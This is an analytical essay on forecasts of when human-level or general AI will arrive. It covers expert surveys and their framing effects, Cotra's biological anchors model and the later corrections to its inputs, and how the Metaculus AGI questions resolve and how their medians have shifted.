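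The question format may influence answers partly by suggestion. To say when the chance of HLMI will reach 90%, a respondent has to imagine a world in which it almost certainly exists. Someone asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years can give a small probability each time without imagining that world. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

The same inconsistency affects much narrower questions. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a question in the 2016 survey about when AI would be able to sort images into categories. People asked for the year when AI would have a 50% chance of doing this said 2020, but people asked for its chance of doing it by 2026 also said 50%.

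### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour is much larger, although the two sound nearly alike. It was 69 years in the 2023 survey and still 56 in the newest one.

Part of the gap comes from the shape of the curves. The 2023 curve for full automation rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, an average of only half a percentage point a year, so a small change in probability can move the 50% date by many years. This also makes changes between surveys look larger than they are. The 50% date for full automation came forward by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but a straight line between the 2022 survey's 10% date (2050) and its 50% date (2164) already gives a 33% chance by 2116. By that estimate, respondents raised the probability for 2116 by about 17 points.

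Flat curves can't explain the whole disagreement, though. A straight line between the 2023 survey's two dates for full automation gives it a chance of only about 15% by 2047, the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because such curves usually rise faster at first, but a large disagreement remains.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that scientific activity continues without major disruption, so people answering the other question may have allowed for wars or bans. But this is very unlikely to explain the whole gap. If HLMI and full automation were the same event, and disruption would prevent it, respondents would have to put the chance of disruption at about 70% to lower their forecast from 50% to 15%. Respondents may also have taken "occupation"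 to include more physical work than "task", or forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers, 91, fell under "computer and mathematical" work, the respondents' own field. To someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate, automating "all occupations" will seem far off.

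Another survey suggests that forecast dates depend heavily on whether the hardest tasks are included. For *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) questioned people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondents gave an even chance that within 25 years AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and that within 50 years it would be able to do 99%.

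The HLMI date is also inconsistent with another forecast. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That gives 2050, three years after the HLMI date, when machines were supposed to be better than people at every task. A different group of people probably answered each question, so the combined forecast could be inconsistent even if no individual was.

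Alexander compares this to a 2010 opinion poll in which more Americans supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals" to do so. He thinks the respondents understood both words, but that people without a settled opinion make one up when asked, and the wording influences their answer. Similarly, an expert who has spent a career on computer vision may never have thought about when machines will do every job.

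### A panel that separates "whether" from "when"

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) handles doubt about AGI's arrival differently, by asking separately whether and when it will arrive. The institute first asked a panel that also makes short-range forecasts how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The experts' median answer was 80%. It then asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it did so before 2100. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

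Readers can easily mistake 2050 for the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that chance falls by 2050, then its chance of arriving by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

To reach an overall chance of 50%, the conditional curve has to climb to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If the second half of the probability is spread evenly over the rest of the century, that happens around 2062. If more of it falls in the 2050s, the date is a few years earlier. (The calculation is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.)

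The condition also affects scoring. If the century ends without AGI, the 80% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.64, but nobody will be able to score the 2050 and 2047 dates, because they applied only if AGI arrived.

The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A system that beat 99% of lawyers and programmers but only 80% of psychotherapists would not qualify. The definition is less demanding than HLMI in one respect, because AI would not need to do physical jobs such as wiring a house. Even so, the researchers surveyed in December 2024 put HLMI in 2042, earlier than the institute's panel put AGI. The institute questioned different people, and it asked about occupations, which seems to push dates later. A majority of the panel must also agree that AGI exists, which could take years after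 the first system qualifies.

Experts may be slow to agree on whether AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it was impossible. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about AI researchers in general, but the respondents disagreed about whether AGI already existed even though they were given the same definition and were judging the same systems.

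### Grading the milestones

Nobody can yet check the dates for HLMI, but the 2016 respondents also dated 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In June 2023, Alexander compared their median dates with events. He counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later, and concluded that the experts had got the overall pace "just right". The only result outside their 90% range was that AI still could not beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

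The experts look less impressive when judged by the dates in his table. Nine milestones had median dates before 2023, so about half should have arrived on time. Only one did, when a program called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019. Three others arrived up to a year late, and five had not arrived. Six milestones that the experts expected in 2026 had already arrived by the end of 2022. The errors roughly cancelled out, but the experts were too optimistic about the tasks they thought were easiest and too pessimistic about several they thought were harder.

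The 2022 respondents did worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected. None could have been late yet, because their earliest median date was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving by then, whereas a well-calibrated group should expect only about three of the 32 milestones to arrive that early. The misses weren't independent, since ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, but the respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They also gave future dates to things that AI had already done. Pluribus had won its games three years before the survey, but they expected AI to reach that standard in 2027.

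Some respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood a question about something that had already happened, but that doesn't explain the forecasts for the ChatGPT milestones, which nobody had met yet. Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. Forecasters may reasonably choose a later date after a period of slow progress, but AI progress was not slow in those years.

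### When was a milestone met?

Alexander calls his grading "hard and subjective", and the survey's wording contributes to the difficulty. Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, if it chose to. A successful demonstration therefore shows that a task was feasible by then, and probably somewhat earlier, but a task can also be feasible without anyone having demonstrated it. AI may have been unable to beat the best Angry Birds players in 2023, or the leading laboratories may not have spent a year trying.

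The short names of the milestones also leave out important conditions. To meet the Go milestone, a program must beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played, perhaps 50,000. AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol, had probably played a hundred million. For StarCraft, the program must play using only video of the screen. In Alexander's table, the laundry milestone requires AI to fold as well as "the best humans", but the full wording in the 2023 survey requires only the speed and quality of the median clothing-store employee. A grader who relied on the table could date this milestone years too late.

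Many of Alexander's verdicts will be out of date by now. Nine of the milestones he marked as unmet had a median date of 2026 in the first survey, including assembling any Lego set from its instructions and writing a song that could pass for one by Taylor Swift. By the end of 2026, a new grader could mark each as early, on time or late, and would have a much larger sample than he did.

### Who answers the invitations?

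About 85% of the people invited in 2023 didn't respond, and if their views differ from those of the people who did, the published dates misstate what researchers as a whole expect. One reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. That comment was about the questions on risk, but the dates could be biased in the same way if people who expect HLMI soon are keener to discuss it.

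Selection of this kind has affected other surveys. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey came from a conference on AGI, and that group was the most eager to take part. Only 29 of the 170 were among the most cited authors in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at two general AI conferences.

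Grace's *FAQ* for AI Impacts describes how her team tries to avoid this. They write to individual authors instead of letting the survey spread by word of mouth. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents could receive $50. The response rate of 15% is also not unusually low. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but suggested about 10% for mailing lists this large. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end.

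The team also looked up non-respondents to see how they differed from respondents. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for that difference would make the overall date earlier, whereas critics worry that it should be later.

These replies make a large bias less likely but don't rule it out. Grace's strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of advanced AI gave a median risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment of 5%, the same as the median for all respondents. That supports the risk figures, but she doesn't give the same comparison for dates. Researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list, and Portfolio reports that the survey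 team thinks they are probably underrepresented in the latest survey. These researchers have seen the most advanced systems before anyone else, but they also have the most reason to believe in those systems, so including them would not necessarily improve the forecast.

### Can AI researchers forecast AI?

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might be bad at forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues say that they know of no special forecasting skill among their respondents, and that experts in other fields have often forecast poorly. Respondents also disagreed so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. Their years in the field and citation counts had no significant effect on the dates they gave for high-level machine intelligence.

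A crowd's average forecast can be accurate even if its members' forecasts are not, because many of the errors cancel out when some people guess too early and others too late. But averaging can't remove an error that most people share. The average answers to the two question formats differ by 17 years even with more than 1,700 respondents, and doubling that number would only make the estimate of the gap more precise.

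AI Impacts makes a more modest case. Grace argues that governments and companies can't avoid betting on when advanced AI will arrive, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She accepts that the survey estimates are rough. Alexander reached a similar view in 2023, despite his criticisms. He put the best guess for AI that can do anything humans can do at 10 to 40 years away, or between 2033 and 2063, with a wide margin on either side. All four HLMI dates fall in that range, but none of the dates for full automation do. The surveys give some reason to plan for the whole range, but because different question formats produce answers 17 years apart, planners can't use them to decide whether 2042 is a better guess than 2055.

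## The biological anchors model of 2020

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, shared a report called *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* on the forum LessWrong, along with the program that did the arithmetic. She explained how she reached her dates, which the survey respondents hadn't had to do, and gave enough detail that other people could redo her calculation with different numbers. In her covering post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux".

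On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Cotra described transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, or roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. That is easier to check than a comparison with the industrial revolution. Her model estimates when somebody could first afford to train such a system, which would be slightly before the faster growth.

### How much computation would it take?

Training an AI model takes many simple calculations, called floating-point operations or FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ of them. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take, so Cotra estimated the number by comparing training with biological processes that have produced intelligence. She called these comparisons anchors and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be about right.

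| Anchor | What Cotra compared training with | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All the calculations a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized model on tasks that take seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with tasks that take hours, days or weeks | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with tasks that take months or years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
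| Evolution | All the calculations in animals' brains since brains evolved | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

The last 10%, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The extremes are very far apart. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second for thirty years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ in all, only about three times as many as GPT-3's training took. Cotra's figure for evolution was about 10⁴¹, almost all of it from nematode worms. (Scott Alexander gives 10⁴⁵ in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his 2026 retrospective, which looks like a slip.)

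The three horizon anchors carry 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do roughly as many calculations per second as a brain. She then used scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers had measured in smaller models, to estimate how much data a model of that size would need. Finally, she multiplied by the "effective horizon length", roughly how long the model has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well:

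training computation = calculations per second × pieces of data × seconds per piece

Suppose a model does 10¹⁶ calculations a second and needs 22 trillion pieces of data, roughly the median in her report. Training it requires about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if each piece takes a second, 2 × 10³⁴ if each takes a day, and 7 × 10³⁶ if each takes a year. The choice of horizon alone changes the answer by a factor of more than 10 million.

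### When could anyone afford it?

Cotra then projected how much developers would spend on a single model, how many calculations a dollar would buy, and how much better algorithms would reduce the number of calculations needed. Multiplying the three together gives the effective compute that a developer could afford in a given year. Each anchor contributes to the probability for year *y* according to its weight *w* and the chance that its requirement *C* is no greater than the affordable amount *A*(*y*):

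P(*y*) = Σ *wᵢ* × P(*Cᵢ* ≤ *A*(*y*))

In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the report on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives its results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The probability stays well below 100% partly because Cotra set aside 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She attributed most of the change from her 2020 forecast to further thought and discussion rather than to events.

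Cotra's most important reason was that she now thought a less capable system would be enough. She had been imagining one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. Now she thought automating most of the work of AI research would suffice, because that would soon produce systems that could do the rest. If AI researchers were ten years of work away from building an AI scientist, for example, AI systems that made their work ten times faster would cut that to one year. AI research also seemed easier to learn from short tasks, so she lowered her estimates of both model size and horizon length.

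The medians of 2052 and 2040 are therefore for somewhat different events, so the twelve-year gap between them is not simply a change in Cotra's forecast for one event.

Other evidence was mixed. AI systems had improved faster on some benchmarks than forecasters expected, but companies had found fewer commercial uses for language models than Cotra expected. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had shown that developers should increase training data in proportion to a model's size *N*. Cotra had assumed that data should grow as *N*⁰·⁸, so a brain-sized model now seemed to need more data and computation. Because she had fixed the model's size, this pointed to a later arrival. One reader of her update objected that a better way to train models should make AI arrive sooner, which would be true if she had instead fixed how capable the model had to be.

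Cotra published several points on her curve, so readers could also check its shape. They calculated that her probability rose by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year until 2050. She replied that the current boom in spending would be hard to sustain if it had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s. Readers also noticed that she gave about 10% by 2026 but only five more points over the next four years, and she agreed that the 2026 figure seemed a bit too high. If no transformative AI exists at the end of 2026, the 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01.

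### Checking the inputs against data

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's approach in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In his model, AI systems speed up hardware and software research before they can do every job. He estimated that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives about three years for the step from 20% to 100%.

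In his retrospective, Alexander compares both models with figures for 2020 to 2025 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. He thinks Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing, although they ignored changes in the length of training runs. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, far below Epoch's figure of 3.0. According to Alexander, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

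A simplified example shows how much this matters. Replace all the anchors with a single requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude more than the 10²³ that Alexander gives for GPT-3. If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, a developer can afford the training run after

12 / log₁₀ *g*

years. At 3.6 times a year, that takes 21.6 years from 2020, and at 10.7 times a year it takes 11.7. (The slower rate gives 2042, ten years before Cotra's median, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly later on.)

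Cotra said that her estimate of algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had researched least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition programs released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. By 2019 the best one needed one forty-fourth of the computation AlexNet had used, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because nobody could optimise for it directly and it might require advances in several areas at once. She therefore lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years.

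That adjustment explains less than half of the error. A 16-month halving time means 1.7-fold progress a year, which in the simplified example shortens the wait from 21.6 years to about 18. Using Epoch's threefold progress instead shortens it by another five years, to about 13. Alexander says later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 program was an easy task by then, and fewer large improvements were left to find.

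### What the original comparison found

Alexander took the comparison from John Crox's *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025), but his account doesn't quite match it. Crox says effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's model and about 12-fold in Epoch's data. In the simplified example, those rates give 30.2 and 11.1 years, a wider gap than Alexander's figures give. Alexander also uses 3.6 both for the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected and for the growth in physical computation that Epoch measured.

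The settings Crox lists for training spending in Davidson's model combine to give growth of about 1.9-fold a year. Epoch estimates that spending has grown about 2.5-fold a year and that physical computation, which also depends on price and the length of training runs, has grown four- to fivefold. On these numbers, Davidson underestimated growth in physical computation by about as large a factor as he underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra's spending assumptions may have been better than his.

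The biggest difference concerns the date. Alexander says that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Epoch's numbers replace the old ones. But Crox made two changes, and only one of them used Epoch's growth rates:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | About 2040 |
| With Epoch's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| With a lower training requirement for AGI | 2032 |
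| With both changes | Late 2028 |
| With both changes, averaged over three scenarios | About 2030 |

Crox's second change was to lower the training requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, a factor of 5,000. He judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's estimate of the distance between 1% and 100% automation to work out how much more computation full automation would take. He calls this change "more debatable" and says the date would move substantially if the true share was 0.25% or 15%. Epoch's growth rates alone account for about six years of the change in the forecast, and the rest depends on Crox's judgement of how capable AI already was. He also averaged in scenarios in which growth slows down. In his most aggressive scenario, AI automates all tasks by the end of 2026, which now looks almost certain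 not to happen.

Some of Epoch's growth rates are more reliable than others. Anyone with a company's accounts can add up what it spends on chips, but researchers have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing models. Crox warns that there are few data points and that Epoch can't fully separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data.

### Which objections have held up?

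Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation they would need given that knowledge. He said we can extrapolate the first from a graph, but the second is much harder to measure and we know almost nothing about the third. He was also confident that a good enough engineer could build a mind that needs fewer calculations than a brain, because evolution had left the brain so inefficient.

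Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) defends the report as one tool for thinking about dates, not a complete forecast. This fairly describes what Cotra claimed, but people still quoted the report's median.

Yudkowsky's doubts about the second and third quantities have held up well. Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress, and Crox could change the training requirement by a factor of 5,000 without any direct measurement of it. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make extrapolation useless, but according to Alexander, this had not happened by February 2026. The biggest change Alexander found came around 2024, when models began to do much more computation while answering, and he doesn't think it was large enough to count as a new approach. He still credits Yudkowsky with being right that AGI would come well before the 2050s, but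 it is too early to say that because AGI has not arrived.

Many critics thought the anchors were absurd, especially the nematodes, but Alexander says the estimates barely change if we keep only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. He also thinks the shortest horizon has been ruled out, since AI can already do tasks that take people hours without being AGI. However, Cotra's horizon measures the length of the *training* tasks, and a model trained on short tasks might still be able to do long ones. So the success of today's models on tasks of several hours doesn't settle which anchor was right.

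The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, whose criticism Alexander summarises, argued that the forecast from Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. If computing gets cheaper indefinitely, somebody can eventually afford any training run, even one that simulates evolution. So far, cheaper computing has mattered less than this argument suggests. In the data Crox uses, spending on training grows 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grows by 35% to 60%. Nostalgebraist's more important criticism, made almost in passing and before Epoch's data existed, was that the model's forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image recognition.

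A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had used a higher number for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date in the 2050s, though not necessarily deliberately. Alexander replied that she had little freedom over the algorithm estimate because she had found only one suitable study. The commenter pointed out that she had plenty of freedom elsewhere, since she shortened her timeline in 2022 by changing other parts of the model. There is no way to test what she would have done, but anyone can use her program to see which assumptions a date in the 2030s would have required.

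### Why the range was too narrow

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the criticism that best explains why Cotra gave early dates so little probability. Alexander quotes him as saying the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for important quantities, such as how quickly computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Cotra spread the training requirement over many orders of magnitude, but in each version of the forecast she treated these rates as known. The model therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

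The simplified example can also treat the compute requirement as uncertain, following a bell curve centred on twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, with about a two-thirds chance of lying between eight and sixteen. The chance that somebody can afford the training run within twelve years is then 9% if effective compute is certain to grow 3.6-fold a year, and 54% if it is certain to grow 10.7-fold.

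Now suppose the forecaster thinks 3.6 is probably right but gives the faster rate a 20% chance. Her probability for the first twelve years becomes

0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.18

which is twice as high as before. Her median moves only from 21.6 years to about 19.4. A forecaster who checks only her median could easily conclude that the uncertainty about growth hardly matters.

Allowing for slow growth as well doesn't cancel this out. If she moves another 20% of her weight from the 3.6-fold rate to a twofold rate, the chance within twelve years falls only from 18% to about 17%, because there was already little probability on early dates under the 3.6-fold rate.

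Cotra let readers change her parameters and told them which mattered most. But each growth rate a reader tries gives a different curve, and the reader has to decide how likely each rate is before combining the curves. Alexander thinks putting probability distributions on the growth rates might have shown Cotra in 2020 how much her forecast depended on algorithms.

### Scoring the inputs before the forecast

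Nobody can yet score Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will become affordable, but people have been able to check her assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms for years. Because she published those assumptions along with the date 2052, critics in 2025 who thought the date was too late could trace the problem to a study of image recognition.

Publishing the model also let people who disagreed with her change its assumptions. One reader argued on LessWrong that even someone who thought the real bottleneck was data, not computation, could use the framework by entering a much higher requirement and a different rate of improvement. He compared it to a climate model rather than to extending a graph of past temperatures.

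The training requirement is the hardest part to score, because no one can confirm that an amount of computation is enough until someone trains a transformative model. Until then, developers can only rule out amounts for the methods they have. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about thirty times as much as a brain performs in thirty years, and it did not make the economy grow ten times faster.

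A forecaster can also get the inputs right and still be wrong about AI. Yudkowsky's example is Hans Moravec, who predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that supercomputers would perform 10¹³ calculations a second by about 2010. He thought this was enough to match the brain, so he expected human-level AI at around the same time. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, running at about 3.6 × 10¹³ calculations a second. Anyone who judged Moravec's forecast that year by computing power alone would have had good reason to trust his date for AI, which was still eight years away.

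## Metaculus questions on when general AI will arrive

Anyone can sign up to predict future events on the forecasting website Metaculus. Its two best-known questions on AI have written rules for deciding when the event has happened, which Cotra's model and her critics' dates lacked. One question, open since January 2020, asks when the first "weakly general AI system" will appear. The other, opened that August, asks the same about the first "general AI system". Close to two thousand people have answered each, and writers often quote the median forecasts as dates for AGI.

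### What would count as weakly general AI

Metaculus' weak question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. To qualify, a single system must pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (March 2026) reported that Stefan Schubert thought AI had passed all of them except the video game test.

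| Test | What the system must do | Schubert's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass one of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | Score 90% on a robust version | GPT-3 |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | GPT-4 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Learn to explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play, from the screen alone | None |

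The tally applies the question's criteria loosely. GPT-4.5's best-known success came in Jones and Bergen's tests, where conversations lasted only five minutes. A good score on the original Winograd problems would not be enough, because the question requires a tougher version. Schubert's candidates are three different systems, while the question requires a single system integrated enough to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report its progress in the game.

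A leading model of 2026 could probably pass the mathematics and pronoun tests on its own, but it is less clear that it could manage *Montezuma's Revenge*, which needs well-timed jumps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps, but that game gives the player unlimited time to make each decision.

### The harder question and its model Ferrari

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) also requires a single system to pass four tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, reproduces an older version of the rules:

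- The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and are trying to unmask it.
- It must control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- It must average at least 90% on MMLU, the test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, with one attempt at each.

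The leading language models of 2026 almost certainly reach the 90% average on MMLU, since companies were already reporting scores of about that level in 2024. They may well pass the programming test too, though developers now tend to report results on harder tests. Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of a system passing the long Turing test or assembling the Ferrari. A robot built only for assembly would fail the other three tests.

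The rules have also changed. By March 2026, the copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* no longer included the minimum of 75% in every subject. The question opened in 2020 but refers to a "circa-2021" model kit, so somebody probably rewrote that part too. People who forecast in the first months and never updated their forecasts may have been predicting a slightly different event.

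### Who runs the tests?

The organisers of the Loebner Prize dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended the contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the 2018 rules. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool two of the four judges to win silver.

The post's author considered this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one in which someone looks for the system's weak points and keeps probing them. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would pass all four tests by July 2024, which the author found hard to imagine. The question was still open after that date.

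Metaculus once had a separate question about the prize itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Five people forecast on it, with a median of July 2031, and the site resolved it as "ambiguous", presumably because there was no longer a medal to win. The weak question can still resolve without the prize because it accepts any test of the same type, but somebody has to organise one.

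Traders argued about this in the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market based on the Metaculus question. Noa Nabeshima asked what would happen if nobody tried a Loebner-style test but some experts thought a system would pass. The market's creator, Victor Li, replied that he would resolve it as "yes" if he believed the system qualified and most industry experts agreed. He expected weak AGI to exist by the deadline but bet on "no" because he doubted that the experts would recognise it. Another trader objected to relying on industry experts, comparing it to asking a car salesman how good the car is.

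The SAT rule was also a problem. One trader bet that every current language model had SAT questions in its training data, and that no company would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. If that's right, models far better at mathematics than the average student could all fail because of their training data. People also disagreed about which tests remained, even though they had the same written rules. Another trader thought AI had met every requirement except the Turing test and the need for one unified system, and someone replied that *Montezuma's Revenge* was still unsolved. Schubert later crossed off the Turing test, leaving only the game.

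Neither Metaculus question strictly requires a test, since both accept a "confident credible statement" from the system's developers. A company could therefore settle a question by announcing that its system qualifies, if people believed the announcement, or leave it unsettled for years by not making one. If there is a dispute over the weak question, its author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. On the general question, the same kind of panel can declare that the event has happened without a demonstration or a statement.

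Both questions resolve to the date when someone first publicly described the successful system and its abilities, even if the panel decides later that it succeeded. For example, if the panel decided in 2028 that a model announced in 2026 had been good enough, the answer would be 2026.

### How the site forms and scores its forecast

Metaculus forecasters use sliders to spread their probability over a range of dates, and they can change their forecasts whenever they like. The site combines everybody's latest forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, and publishes the median along with the dates by which the combined probability reaches 25% and 75%. The forecaster count includes people who haven't looked at the question for years. The median can move because different people revised their forecasts that month.

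When a question resolves, a forecaster earns more points if she placed more probability near the right date. Her earlier forecasts also count. Metaculus's help text distinguished the points for a current prediction from the total over the life of the question. Neither AGI question has resolved yet, and both are scheduled to stay open until about 2200.

The site also lists a "spot scoring time", when it takes a snapshot of the forecasts to score. For Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), that was 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened. The resulting score doesn't reflect anything people have learned since.

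### The medians from 2020 onwards

The forecast arrival dates moved much closer at first. Sarma and colleagues describe Metaculus estimates as moving from fifty years away to five, and Kurzweil recalled a similar change. When Li created his market, the median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025, which has since passed.

Since then the medians have wandered.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
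|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, before July 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| 20 March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
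| Undated, after March 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Forecaster and comment counts give rough dates for the undated readings. The weak question had 592 comments in March 2026 and 682 at the last reading in the table. That reading is probably newer than the July one, because otherwise the median date would have had to move seven months closer and then almost a year further away, all between March and July. If it is the newest, forecasters have since reversed most of the delay.

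Sarma and colleagues mention "five years", which fits the general question's median in February 2025. By the time their review came out in 2026, the median date was more than six years away.

### Why the weak question's date moved later

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved later by sixteen months, even though AI did not slow down in that time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated it. So Metaculus forecasters seem to have moved their estimate in the wrong direction.

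Passing time may explain all of it. On 31 August 2025, forecasters collectively gave weakly general AI a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. With straight lines between those points, they had placed about 36% on dates before 26 July 2026. Under the rule for a date that passes without the event, the new median should be where the old curve reached

(1 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.68

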